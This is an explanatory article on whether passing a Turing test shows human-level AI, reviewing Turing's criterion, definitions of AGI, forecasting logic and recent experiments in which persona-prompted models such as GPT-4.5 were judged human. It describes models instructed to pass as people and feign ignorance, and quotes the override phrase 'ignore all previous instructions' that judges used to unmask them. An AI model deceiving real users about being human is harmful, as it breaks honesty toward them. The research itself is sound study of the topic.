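# Turing Tests and Human-Level AI: Does Passing One Show the Other?

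## What is a Turing test, and what would it mean for one to entail human-level AI?

In a Turing test, a judge converses by text with hidden partners and tries to work out which of them is a machine. The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed it as the "imitation game" in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, to replace the question of whether machines can think. Many later writers treated a pass as a sign of human-level AI, which in its loosest sense means a machine that matches people across the range of intellectual work. The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, set out the rules of a bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor based on this view. Forecasters have also included Turing tests in their questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a near-synonym of human-level AI.

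For decades nobody had to decide whether the reading was right, because no machine came close to passing. But Jones and Bergen (2026) reported in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* that judges who talked to a real person and OpenAI's language model GPT-4.5 side by side took the model for the human in 73% of games when the model had instructions to play a particular kind of person.

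### The game and the forecast

Turing began with a party game that has no machine in it. A man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who knows them only as X and Y and has to say which is the man. The man tries to bring about a wrong answer. The woman tries to help the interrogator, and Turing thought her best strategy was probably to tell the truth, though she gains nothing by protesting that she is the woman, since the man can write the same. The players answer by typewriter or teleprinter so that their voices give nothing away. Turing then let a machine take the man's part and put his new question: will the interrogator go wrong as often in this game as in the game between a man and a woman? (Recent papers often call the hidden partners "witnesses", and many people call the interrogator the judge.)

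The wording leaves some doubt about whether the machine should imitate a woman or simply a person. When Turing restated the question a few pages later, he gave the other part to a man, and most readers have taken the game to be a machine against a person of either sex. The textual evidence in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* favors that reading, though a minority still disagrees.

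Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" because he thought that anyone who tried to settle it from the ordinary meaning of the words would end up taking an opinion poll. He asked instead whether there are imaginable digital computers that would do well in the imitation game, and he said explicitly that he did not mean the computers of 1950.

The judge may ask about nearly anything. In Turing's sample exchange, the judge asks for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, the solution to a chess problem, and the sum of 34957 and 70764. The witness declines to write the sonnet, saying it never could write poetry, and solves the chess problem in 15 seconds. It takes about 30 seconds to answer the sum with 105621, which is 100 too low. To pass, a machine has to share human weaknesses or fake them. It does not need a human body, because the judge cannot see, hear or touch the witnesses, or demand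 that they demonstrate their strength. Turing saw this as an advantage, since it drew "a fairly sharp line between the physical and the intellectual capacities of a man."

Turing's criterion compares two error rates, and he attached no number to it. The famous numbers come from a separate passage, where he wrote that he believed it would be possible in about fifty years to program computers to play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning.

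That sentence implies that the judge is wrong at least 30% of the time, and over the years the 30% came to be treated as a pass mark. In the best-known case, the University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014) announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot in the character of a 13-year-old boy, had passed. The university said a program passes if more than 30% of judges mistake it for a human in five-minute conversations, and 33% of the 30 judges had done so. Physics Today's *Competition claims a computer has passed the Turing test* (2014) gave the same rule two days later. Murray Shanahan, a professor of computing, objected in Imperial College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test* that Turing never set a 30% boundary. He said the figure was Turing's belief about the year 2000, and the criterion was the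 comparison with the man-and-woman game.

Shanahan was right about the text, and the arithmetic supports him. Each Reading judge talked to a person and a machine at the same time, so a judge guessing at random would have been wrong half the time. Judges usually catch a machine that fools 30% of them. Turing also predicted in 1952, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, that a machine would need at least 100 years to pass the unrestricted test. He may have grown more pessimistic in two years, but more likely he never meant his forecast for 2000 as a prediction that a machine would pass.

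The 2014 Reading result does not establish that Turing's forecast had come true, because ten wrong verdicts out of 30 are compatible with a true error rate anywhere from about 19% to 51% (95% confidence interval). If fooling a third of a small panel were enough, earlier programs had already done it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites PC Therapist, which fooled half its judges in 1991, and Cleverbot, which fooled a larger share in 2011, both in very small trials.

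### What Turing left open

A tester can change the five minutes and the 70% without changing the test, and Turing fixed few of the other settings. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, he did not specify how long a game should last, how many games a machine should play, or even that there must be a time limit. Kurzweil, who had to set terms for a wager on the game, called him "very specifically nonspecific" and chose two-hour interviews. Jones and Bergen add that Turing gave no guidance on whether the judges should be laypeople or experts, what the participants should know about one another beforehand, or what incentives they should have.

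These choices can decide the result. A judge who attends the same university as the human witness can, unlike a stranger, ask where to get lunch on campus. The judge's goal also matters. In an adversarial test, judges ask whatever is most likely to expose the machine, while volunteers without that instruction may simply chat.

Writers use at least three rules for what counts as a pass. Some use the 30% threshold from Turing's forecast. Others require the machine to do better than chance, which means persuading the judge that it is the human in more than half of games. Others follow Turing's wording and compare the judge's error rate with the rate in the man-and-woman game. Suppose judges are wrong in 40% of games between a man and a woman, and mistake a certain machine for the human in 45% of games. The machine passes under the 30% rule and Turing's comparison but fails under the chance rule.

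Jones and Bergen used a variant of the chance rule. They measured each machine's win rate, the share of games in which the judge picks the machine as the human, and counted a pass when the win rate was not significantly below 50%. Small samples and lazy judges make this test easier to pass because they make a shortfall harder to detect. As a safeguard, they checked that the judges could identify ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, as a machine.

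Turing tests also differ in the number of witnesses. In a three-party test, the format Turing proposed in 1950, the judge talks to a human and a machine at once and picks the human. In a two-party test, the judge talks to one witness and says whether it is human. Turing described a version of the two-party test with a jury in 1952. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, he recognized that jurors who feared the embarrassment of being fooled might say "machine" every time without proper thought.

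The same weakness makes two-party scores hard to interpret. If judges call a machine human in 60% of conversations but call real people human in 80%, they can tell the difference. In a three-party test, the win rate can be compared with the 50% that guessing would yield. Jones and Bergen also expect the three-party test to be harder for the machine, because the judge can compare it with a person and knows that exactly one of the two is artificial. They take a good two-party score to mean that people easily mistake the machine for a human, and draw a stronger conclusion from a 50% win rate against a real person, which is that these judges could not tell the two apart in the time they had.

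### What counts as human-level AI

Human-level AI is no better defined than the Turing test. Current definitions fall into roughly three families, and a Turing test plays a different role in each.

Some definitions of human-level AI are lists of tests. The forecasting site Metaculus has a question on the first "weakly general" AI system, with a Turing test among its four conditions. The rules of Kurzweil's bet amount to a list with one item, since he regards a computer as having demonstrated human-level intelligence if the judges cannot reliably identify it. People who disagree about everything else can still agree on whether a system has passed the tests on a list, but a system may pass them all and be able to do little else.

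Other definitions are based on performance across occupations. The survey behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform the 90th-percentile human professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. The baseline is human performance in 2025. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. This standard is much higher than matching a person, since no one is in the top tenth of every profession. The cost limit would also exclude a system that had the required ability but was too expensive.

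The remaining family of definitions requires sufficient breadth and depth of ability, without a fixed list of tasks. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) defend one in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*. As Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego describes it, breadth means ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning, and depth means strong performance within them. The definition doesn't require perfection, mastery of every subject, a humanlike way of thinking or superhuman ability, on the ground that no individual human has to be perfect or universal to count as intelligent. Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest, "Turing-test level", covers basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second covers expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level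 problem solving in several fields. The highest covers revolutionary scientific discoveries. They hold that the best language models have reached the lower two tiers, and that by reasonable standards this is already AGI.

In February 2026, Chen and colleagues announced that human-level AI had arrived. That spring, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave 2050 as the date for AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100. At least part of that gap comes from different definitions rather than different views of what the machines can do. Any claim that passing a Turing test does or does not show human-level AI is similarly ambiguous until we know which definition of human-level AI it uses.

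### Sufficient, necessary, and what "passing" means

Passing a Turing test entails human-level AI if no system could pass without having human-level ability. A single counterexample would defeat the entailment, even if passing and human-level ability nearly always went together. If the entailment holds, passing is sufficient for human-level AI. Whether passing is necessary is a separate question, which depends on whether a system could have human-level ability and still be unable to pass. Showing that passing is sufficient would not show that it is necessary, or vice versa.

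Turing held that doing well in the game is sufficient for thinking but not necessary. He observed that a man pretending to be a machine would do badly, because his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away, and he allowed that a machine might likewise do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a man does. He called this objection to the game "a very strong one" but set it aside because it would not matter if a machine could play well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Luciano Floridi and his co-author Massimo Chiriatti took the reverse position in 2020, that passing the test is necessary for an AI to be intelligent but not sufficient.

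Some definitions of human-level AI build in a link to the Turing test. The Metaculus question on weakly general AI includes a Turing test among its conditions, so passing that test is necessary by definition. Under Kurzweil's rules, passing is sufficient by definition. If human-level AI is instead defined by the occupations a machine can perform, neither holds automatically, and we have to ask what sort of machine could pass the test without being able to do the jobs, or the reverse.

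Whether a pass entails human-level AI can depend on which machines we count as possible. Philosophers looking for a counterexample may use a machine that finds each reply in a lookup table too big to fit in the universe, while someone forecasting the next ten years need only consider machines that someone might build. Even if a pass doesn't entail human-level AI, it may be good evidence for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as the most plausible reading of Turing, with the evidence growing stronger with longer sessions, more skilled judges and more games.

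"Passing" can also mean several things. A system may be able to pass under suitable instructions, it may be disposed to pass without special prompting, or it may have been shown to pass in a public test. Today's language models have the ability without the disposition. Jones and Bergen found that the same models did much worse without detailed instructions on what kind of person to play, and they note that a model with no prompt would fail simply because it would admit to being an AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a machine that refuses on moral grounds to lie. The judge could unmask it by asking "Are you a machine?" but would learn nothing about its intelligence. If human-level AI entails passing in any of these senses, it entails the ability to pass, since it would be strange to expect every human-level AI to be inclined to impersonate people.

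Somebody has to organise a Turing test before a machine can publicly demonstrate that it can pass. Kurzweil wins his bet with Kapor only if a computer passes in a formal session before the end of 2029, and whoever calls for an early session must also arrange the funding. If a computer could have passed but nobody entered it, Kapor would still win.

### A rule for forecasts

Entailment puts a constraint on anyone who forecasts both things. Suppose that A entails B. Then in every possible future in which A has come true by year t, B has come true by year t as well, and there may be further futures in which B has come true and A has not. So for every year t:

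P(A by year t) ≤ P(B by year t)

The median date of an event is the year in which its probability first reaches 50%. By the median date for A, the probability of B must also be at least 50%, so the median date for A cannot be earlier than the median date for B.

Take an invented forecaster who believes that human-level AI entails the ability to pass a hard Turing test, and who gives these probabilities:

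| By the end of | Human-level AI exists | Some machine is able to pass |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 15% | 35% |
| 2030 | 30% | 50% |
| 2034 | 50% | 70% |

Her medians are 2034 for human-level AI and 2030 for a machine able to pass, which is consistent. Suppose a colleague gives human-level AI a 50% chance by 2030 and a machine able to pass only 40%. He must then give at least a 10% chance (the difference between the two figures) to there being a human-level AI in 2030 but no machine able to pass. He can hold that view only if he rejects the claim that human-level AI entails a machine able to pass. Otherwise, he has to change at least one of his numbers.

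Forecast dates that come in the order the rule permits are consistent with the entailment but do not support it. Many people would expect the next football World Cup before the first crewed landing on Mars, and no one concludes from this that a Mars landing entails a World Cup.

Two mistakes are easy to make in applying the rule. The first is to confuse the ability to pass a test with a public demonstration of that ability. If a human-level AI appears in March 2030 and nobody runs the test until 2031, the first public pass comes after human-level AI, but this doesn't contradict an entailment about ability. The second is to compare a conditional median with an ordinary one. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, and 2050 is the median arrival year if it does. If one person had given both figures, their ordinary median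 would be the year in which the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, because 62.5% of 80% is 50%. That year falls between 2050 and 2065, when the conditional probability reaches 75%.

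## How often have language models been judged human?

Before language models, programs did badly in organised Turing tests. The Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest that ran from 1991 to 2019, offered a silver medal to any program that fooled half the judges in a three-party test. No entrant won it, according to *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025). Since 2023, judges in text-only experiments have taken language models for human between 3% and 77% of the time. Much of that spread comes from the instructions the experimenters gave the model and from whether the judges had a real person to compare it with.

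### Two-party tests

The largest experiment was an online game, described in *Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023), in which more than 1.5 million people held over 10 million two-minute chats in a month. Each player talked to another player or to a bot and then guessed which it was. The team, from the Israeli AI company AI21 Labs, built the bots on several language models, including its own Jurassic-2 and OpenAI's GPT-4. Every bot played a character with a name, a job, a home town and often bad spelling. The team slowed the bots to human typing speed and programmed some of them to leave the chat if a player was offensive.

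Players correctly guessed whether their partner was a person or a bot in 68% of chats. They were right in 73% of chats with a person and 60% of chats with a bot, mistaking the bot for a person in the other 40%.

Jannai and colleagues compared the 68% with the 70% in Turing's forecast, though they acknowledged that he had allowed five minutes. The 68% also combines guesses about bots with guesses about people. Players had 20 seconds to write each message of up to 100 characters, so each side usually sent four or five messages. Many players also pretended to be bots for fun, and variants of "As an AI language model" were among the most common phrases humans typed. This probably lowered the real people's score and made the bots look better by comparison.

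Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego built a public website for games between a judge and a witness, limited to five minutes. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) reports that 1,979 people played 6,845 games. Jones and Bergen discarded 2,115 of these, leaving 4,730, nearly always because the judge had met a machine in each of the previous three games and might have stopped expecting human witnesses.

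The study tested 45 combinations of model, prompt and temperature (a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is), and an algorithm assigned more games to the combinations that were doing well. Judges called GPT-4 human in 6% to 49.7% of games, depending mainly on the prompt. The most successful prompt told the model to be young and a little sassy, spell badly, be poor at maths, and not try very hard to convince anyone. Judges called this version human in 49.7% of 855 games, compared with 66% of 793 games for real people. No version of GPT-3.5, the older model, got above 20%.

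Jones and Bergen also included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum. It matches patterns in what the user types and fills in a stock reply. The script they used casts it as a psychotherapist who turns many of the user's remarks into questions. People who used the original program attributed human qualities to it, a tendency now called the ELIZA effect. That history makes ELIZA a useful control. If judges often mistake it for a person, they are either credulous or not trying, and a language model's good score with the same judges means little.

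Judges in the public test called ELIZA human in 22% of 171 games, more often than any version of GPT-3.5. Some judges explained that ELIZA seemed too bad to be a current AI.

The paper on the public test lists its weaknesses. Players were unpaid and recruited through social media, and some human witnesses pretended to be machines. Choosing the best of 45 combinations after seeing the results also tends to overstate how well the winner performs. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, therefore ran a controlled version. They preregistered it, committing publicly to their hypotheses and analyses before collecting data. They recruited 500 people through Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants, and each person played one game. One group served as human witnesses. The others were judges, randomly assigned to question a person,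 GPT-4, GPT-3.5 or ELIZA, with about 100 games for each.

Judges called GPT-4 human in 54% of games, GPT-3.5 in 50%, ELIZA in 22% and real people in 67%. GPT-3.5's rate had changed most, rising from 14% of 28 games in the public test, where it had an earlier version of the same prompt. The new experiment used a later release of the model and different judges, so we can't tell which caused the increase.

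Jones and Bergen counted GPT-4's 54% as a pass because it was not significantly different from 50%. They estimated the true rate at between 44% and 63%. But the same judges called people human 67% of the time, and the 13-point gap between people and GPT-4 was statistically significant (p = 0.017). Jones and Bergen had argued in an earlier paper that this comparison may be unfair to the machine, since it has to deceive while the person only has to be honest. That may explain the gap, but judges could still tell the two apart to some degree, so the later paper's title claims more than the figures support.

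Jones, Rathi and colleagues (2025) were more cautious in the published version, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, writing that GPT-4 passed "on some interpretations". They also added a second study, which tested GPT-4o, a newer OpenAI model, with undergraduates as participants. Judges called GPT-4o human in 77% of games and real people human in 71%. Temtsin and colleagues put the number of GPT-4o games at 63, so its true rate could be anywhere from about 67% to 87%. GPT-4o did at least as well as people in this sample, but the study is too small to show that it does better in general.

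| Two-party test | Machine | Judges called the machine human | Judges called people human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jannai and colleagues, online game | Several models | 40% | 73% |
| Jones and Bergen, public website | GPT-4, best prompt | 49.7% | 66% |
| Jones and Bergen, Prolific | GPT-4 | 54% | 67% |
| Jones and colleagues, undergraduates | GPT-4o | 77% | 71% |

All these judges could ask their own questions. *GPT-4 is Judged More Human than Humans* (2025) instead tested how well new human readers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could judge from transcripts of Turing tests. Readers and models were both less accurate than the live judges, and below chance overall. They called the most successful GPT-4 witness human more often than they did the real people.

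### GPT-4 against a real person

GPT-4 did much worse in three-party tests. In *ChatGPT-4 in the Turing Test*, Restrepo Echavarria (2025) reported that judges identified it as the machine because they thought its intellectual abilities surpassed those of an individual human. According to Temtsin and colleagues, who reviewed the experiment, the judge identified the machine in nine of ten seven-minute games.

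Restrepo Echavarria reportedly concluded that ChatGPT-4's probability of passing was 0.98%. But this is the probability that judges who were guessing would be wrong exactly once in ten games, as these judges were, not the probability that the model would pass. If each guess is a coin toss, that probability is 10 × (1/2)¹⁰ = 10/1024, or 0.98%. It is still small enough to show that these judges were not guessing, provided the ten games were independent.

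Giunti (2025), in *ChatGPT-4 in the Turing Test*, replied that rigid criteria and limited data did not fully justify the verdict that ChatGPT-4 fails. The data are limited, since one wrong verdict in ten is compatible with a true win rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. Temtsin and colleagues raised other objections, including that Restrepo Echavarria did not specify whether judges talked to the two witnesses at the same time or one after the other.

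Temtsin and colleagues ran a larger experiment at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. They aimed to follow Turing's instructions exactly and set no time limit because he had set none. Each judge talked to a person and to GPT-4-Turbo. They excluded computer scientists and philosophers from this game because Turing had said in 1952 that judges should not be experts on machines. In the 37 games left after exclusions, the judge picked the machine as the human only once, a win rate of 3%. Allowing for the small sample, the true rate is unlikely to be above about 14%.

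Temtsin and colleagues also ran 37 games between a man and a woman so that they could apply Turing's own criterion, which compares judges' error rates in the two kinds of game. Judges made one error in 37 games with the machine, which falls short unless they almost never mistook the man for the woman. Temtsin and colleagues let both kinds of game run for more than five minutes, and they suggest that shorter time limits may explain other experimenters' positive results.

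The persona prompt is another possible explanation. GPT-4 and GPT-4o did well in two-party tests using a prompt that Jones and Bergen had refined over hundreds of games. Measuring how much the persona matters when a real person is present required running the same models in the same three-party test with and without it.

### GPT-4.5 and LLaMa against a real person

GPT-4.5 had a 73% win rate in a study by Jones and Bergen, which they posted as a preprint in March 2025 and published in May 2026. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates from their university and 158 people from Prolific. Each participant played eight rounds, four as a judge and four as a human witness. The judge saw two chats on a split screen, one with a person and one with a machine, and had up to five minutes to pick the person. Neither witness could see the other's chat. Judges exchanged a median of eight messages in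 4.2 minutes, and they did not learn whether their verdicts were right.

The machines were GPT-4.5, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, GPT-4o and ELIZA. Jones and Bergen had chosen GPT-4.5, LLaMa and the persona prompt from seven models and five prompts in an exploratory study. The persona was an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

In the comparison condition, labelled "no persona", the model still received a good deal of help. It was told that it was about to take part in a Turing test and that its goal was to convince the judge it was human. It also received the instructions given to human participants, some recent news, and details that participants would have in common, such as the payment on Prolific or the current psychology courses. It had to decide what sort of person to be.

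Each judge met four machines: GPT-4.5 with the persona, LLaMa with the persona, one of those two models without it, and one of the two baselines (GPT-4o without the persona, or ELIZA). The persona versions therefore played about twice as many games as the others. The table gives the number of games in which the judge picked the machine as the human.

| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both together |
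|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 74 of 107 (69.2%) | 111 of 147 (75.5%) | 185 of 254 (72.8%) |
| LLaMa, persona | 49 of 108 (45.4%) | 90 of 139 (64.7%) | 139 of 247 (56.3%) |
| LLaMa, no persona | 14 of 53 (26.4%) | 33 of 70 (47.1%) | 47 of 123 (38.2%) |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 18 of 65 (27.7%) | 32 of 76 (42.1%) | 50 of 141 (35.5%) |
| ELIZA | 11 of 60 (18.3%) | 20 of 73 (27.4%) | 31 of 133 (23.3%) |
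| GPT-4o, no persona | 9 of 54 (16.7%) | 18 of 71 (25.4%) | 27 of 125 (21.6%) |

The last column combines the Prolific and undergraduate games. Judges picked GPT-4.5 with the persona in 111 of 147 Prolific games and 74 of 107 undergraduate games, for a total of 185 of 254, or 73%. The paper reports 36% for GPT-4.5 without the persona and 21% for GPT-4o, each within a point of what the counts give. The table covers 1,023 games, while the paper's methods section reports two fewer undergraduate games. Neither discrepancy affects any conclusion.

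The persona roughly doubled GPT-4.5's win rate and raised LLaMa's from 38% to 56%. Without it, neither GPT-4.5 nor GPT-4o did significantly better than ELIZA in either population. Bergen explained in UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* that the models can appear human-like but may be less able to work out what that requires.

Jones and Bergen argue that the need for a persona does not undermine the pass. They point out that every AI system depends on some form of human instruction, and that a person wrote the rules that produce ELIZA's replies. Developers could also train the behaviour into a model so that it no longer needed the prompt. This is a reasonable defence of the claim that the models can pass. But the persona doubled the win rate, so a win rate describes a model together with its prompt, and "GPT-4.5 passes" means that it passes with a particular set of instructions.

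Every machine in the table fooled the undergraduates less often than the Prolific judges. For LLaMa the difference was 19 percentage points, too large to attribute to chance. Jones and Bergen suggest that the undergraduates had more information to judge by because they shared a campus and an age group with the human witnesses. LLaMa's combined rate of 56% averages a rate slightly below half among undergraduates and one well above half among Prolific workers.

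### Does a win rate near 50% show that judges can't tell?

Jones and Bergen count a model as passing if its win rate is not significantly below 50%. To apply this rule, a researcher calculates how often judges who were guessing would produce a shortfall at least as large as the one in the data. If this would happen less than 5% of the time, the researcher concludes that judges can tell the model from a human. Otherwise the model passes, which is awkward because the judges may be unable to tell, or the experiment may have been too small to show that they can.

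GPT-4.5 without the persona met the standard on Prolific partly because it played fewer games than the version with the persona. Judges picked it as the human in 32 of 76 games, or 42%. Guessing would produce a result that low about 9% of the time, so the shortfall from 50% was not significant. If judges had picked it at the same rate over 147 games, the number the persona version played, the model would have failed, because guessing would produce a result that low only about 3% of the time. Jones and Bergen did not claim that it had passed overall, because it fell significantly below chance with the undergraduates.

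Similarly, undergraduates judged LLaMa human in 45% of 108 games. That was not significantly below half, but the true rate could be between about 36% and 55%. At 36%, judges would be picking the real person 64% of the time, and so would be telling the two apart fairly well.

ELIZA's win rate was 23%, significantly below chance in both populations, which addresses one version of this worry, that inattentive judges were simply guessing. But this shows only that the judges could detect a very poor imitation. An experiment can easily detect a machine whose win rate is 23% and miss one whose true rate is 45%. An 80% chance of detecting the second machine would require about 620 games, and no machine in this study played more than 254.

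GPT-4.5 with the persona avoids the problem because its win rate was significantly above 50% in both populations. If judges had been guessing in all 254 games, they would have picked the model about 127 times, give or take 8. They picked it 185 times, which exceeds 127 by more than seven times that margin. Lazy judges who guessed would have pulled the rate towards 50%. If a quarter of the judges had guessed at random, the others must have picked the model about 80% of the time to produce the overall 73%. Each judge met this version of GPT-4.5 only once by design, so a few gullible people playing it repeatedly can't explain the total either.

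One might object that 73% is a different kind of failure, because judges who pick the machine three times out of four are responding to some difference between it and a person, even though they draw the wrong conclusion from it. Jones and Bergen reply that real people also vary in how human they seem. If two people competed as witnesses, judges might well choose one more often because of personality or manner of expression. On their view, a successful machine seems more human than most of its human rivals. That is a sensible standard for a test of imitation, and GPT-4.5 met it in these five-minute games.

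### Fifteen minutes

Because five minutes split between two chats leaves little time for either, Jones and Bergen repeated the test with a 15-minute limit and did not let judges stop early. They recruited 205 people from Prolific, who played 396 games with a median of 22 messages per conversation. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona prompt. They also tested LLaMa with the persona, and ELIZA.

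Judges picked GPT-5 as the human in 89 of 150 games (59%), LLaMa in 84 of 151 (56%) and ELIZA in 16 of 95 (17%). Both language models passed by the paper's rule. GPT-5's rate was just above chance, with a p-value of 0.023 before Jones and Bergen corrected for multiple tests and 0.05 afterwards. The evidence that judges preferred GPT-5 to real people is much weaker than it is for GPT-4.5.

In an August 2026 revision of their paper, Temtsin and colleagues noted that the margin had shrunk and asked whether a still longer game, or one with no time limit, would reverse the result. Comparing GPT-5's 59% with GPT-4.5's 76% among Prolific judges does not answer this, because both the model and the time limit changed.

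LLaMa allows a cleaner comparison because the same model with the same persona faced Prolific judges under both time limits. Its win rate fell from 65% in five-minute games to 56% in fifteen-minute games, and ELIZA's fell from 27% to 17%. Either drop could be chance (p is roughly 0.1 for both), but both systems did worse in the longer games. Within the five-minute games, judges also did better against LLaMa in longer conversations. Extra time probably helps judges somewhat, though tripling it did not bring them above 50% accuracy against either language model.

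Time limits alone probably don't explain why GPT-4-Turbo did so badly in New Zealand. Judges there caught it in 36 of 37 games, while judges in San Diego's 15-minute games caught GPT-5 in 61 of 150. The models were different, but instructions probably matter too, since GPT-4o without a persona had a win rate of only 21% even in five-minute games.

The newest model Jones and Bergen tested is GPT-5, so their win rates do not cover models released in 2026. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) have since tried a harder kind of imitation, in which a language model with ten years of one author's private messages poses as that author to friends and colleagues. Judges correctly picked the author in 13 of 20 rounds, which is not significantly different from chance. With so few rounds, though, the true rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 85%, and Wellyanto and colleagues treat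 the result as only suggestive.

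## What do judges go by when they call a model human?

Jones and Bergen found that judges in the five-minute games with GPT-4.5 and LLaMa mostly made small talk, asking witnesses about their day, their job or where they lived in 61% of games. In 50%, judges probed social and emotional qualities by asking for opinions, feelings, jokes or experiences. They asked outright whether the witness was human in 19% of games, and in 13% they tested its awareness of its situation, such as the weather outside. Only 12% of games included a question about knowledge or reasoning, a category that covers the chess problems and sums in Turing's sample exchange as well as questions about the news. The shares add up to more than 100% because a judge could use several strategies in one game.

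Each judge also wrote down a reason for the verdict. The most common kind, at 27%, was linguistic style, such as a typo or an informal turn of phrase. Another 23% concerned how the conversation went, such as whether it flowed smoothly or a witness dodged questions. Many judges reported only a gut feeling. Jones and Bergen used GPT-4o to sort both the strategies and the reasons into categories, relying on earlier studies in which it had agreed with human raters about as well as the raters agreed with one another.

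People also rely mostly on style when they read conversations they took no part in. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), participants tried to tell real online discussions from generated ones, and 82.5% of their answers about telltale cues mentioned tone, voice or some other feature of style.

Jones and Bergen had already noticed in their 2023 public test that few judges mentioned knowledge or reasoning. They offered two explanations, both of which imply that the verdicts depend little on intellect. The models may have become intelligent enough that judges have to look for other differences. Or social and emotional traits may be more noticeable, so that judges catch a socially clumsy model before they consider its intellect.

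### Which questions and reasons went with correct verdicts

Judges were most accurate when they typed something strange, such as random keystrokes or nonsense words, or attempted a "jailbreak", a message like "ignore all previous instructions" that is meant to override what the model has been told to do. Few judges tried either. Jones and Bergen could not tell whether these messages helped or whether skilful judges were simply more likely to send them. Questions about the weather and about human experience were among the least useful. The text that models learn from is full of answers to questions like what it feels like to be in love.

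In the 2023 test, judges did well by asking about specialised subjects, current events or the time, or by switching to a language other than English. The later prompts addressed several of these weaknesses. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), a preprint, includes the full prompts, which gave every model a list of recent news, the current time and a persona that spoke only American English. Some of the models' improvement between the two experiments therefore came from the experimenters' changes to the prompts.

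Undergraduates asked more logic and maths questions than the Prolific judges did, and they were better at spotting the machines. But they were more accurate with every strategy except one, so their choice of questions probably doesn't explain the difference.

Judges were most accurate when the reason they gave was how a witness handled questions. One judge, for example, noticed that a witness "always asks question back". Judges were also often right when they called a witness human because it had made a mistake or didn't know something that any AI would know. A model that answers everything correctly reveals that it is an AI, so it has to feign ignorance of whatever most people don't know.

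### How a machine can seem more human than people do

Judges occasionally picked the chatbot ELIZA as the human. Some explained that it was sarcastic, or that they didn't think an AI would be so rude. Another chose it because it wasn't helping, "which AI doesn't know how to do". These judges picked ELIZA because it didn't fit their idea of a chatbot, which came from products trained to be polite and helpful, not because it seemed intelligent.

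Jones and Bergen use this to explain how GPT-4.5 could beat real people, an apparent paradox in a test of who seems human. The judge can't directly tell who is human, so she compares each witness with her expectations of how people and AI systems behave, and picks the one that better fits her idea of a person. Suppose she expects a stranger in an online study to be terse and a little bored, and an AI to be thorough and courteous. A real 45-year-old who answers every question in full sentences may lose to a model that types "not much, just chilling". Jones and Bergen say the human witnesses might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

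If this account is right, results will change as judges' expectations change, even when the machines stay the same. These expectations can change within an hour. In *GPT-4 is Judged More Human than Humans*, undergraduates each read 50 transcripts without being told whether they had judged correctly. Many reported that they first looked for formal language and good grammar, but later suspected witnesses who misused slang or were too informal. The undergraduates' accuracy rose slightly as they went on.

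Jones and Bergen conclude that the Turing test measures humanlikeness and does not directly test intelligence. In 1950 intelligence may have looked like the main obstacle to seeming human, which would explain why Turing imagined judges asking about chess and arithmetic. Now that computers do well at such tasks, other differences stand out, and intelligence alone is no longer enough to seem human. Jones and Bergen stated this as fact in the preprint but call it "one interpretation" in the published paper. The softer wording is fair, since an imitation can depend on intelligence without measuring it directly.

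### Can superficial tricks win?

Most of the persona prompt concerns manner, so it matters what judges go by. The model had to play a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, is "always very chill" and doesn't try very hard to convince anyone. It had to leave out full stops at the end of sentences and apostrophes in contractions, and keep most replies under five words. It could use slang in moderation. The character also had no "expansive world knowledge". All the models, with or without the persona, were told to keep their messages very short, so brevity alone can't account for the persona's effect.

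Jones and Bergen concede that judges' attention to style partly supports the charge that the models won by superficial tricks. They answer that seeming plausibly human is not enough in a three-party game, because a machine has to seem more human than half of the real people it is compared with. They argue that models might fail for superficial reasons but "cannot succeed on the basis of these tricks alone".

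Having a real person in the game raises the standard the machine must meet, but it doesn't change what the judge compares. If she decides by punctuation and tone, the witness with the more convincing punctuation and tone wins, even against a real person. The results support this. GPT-4.5 had the same knowledge and reasoning ability with and without the persona, yet the persona doubled its win rate, so the difference did not come from intelligence.

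Their conclusion still holds in a weaker form. The model has to apply the persona sensibly to whatever a stranger asks, which a list of typing rules can't do by itself. Nobody has shown that a system much weaker than LLaMa could beat real people by following the same instructions. The closest evidence is GPT-3.5's two-party score with a similar prompt, which was lower than the score for real people.

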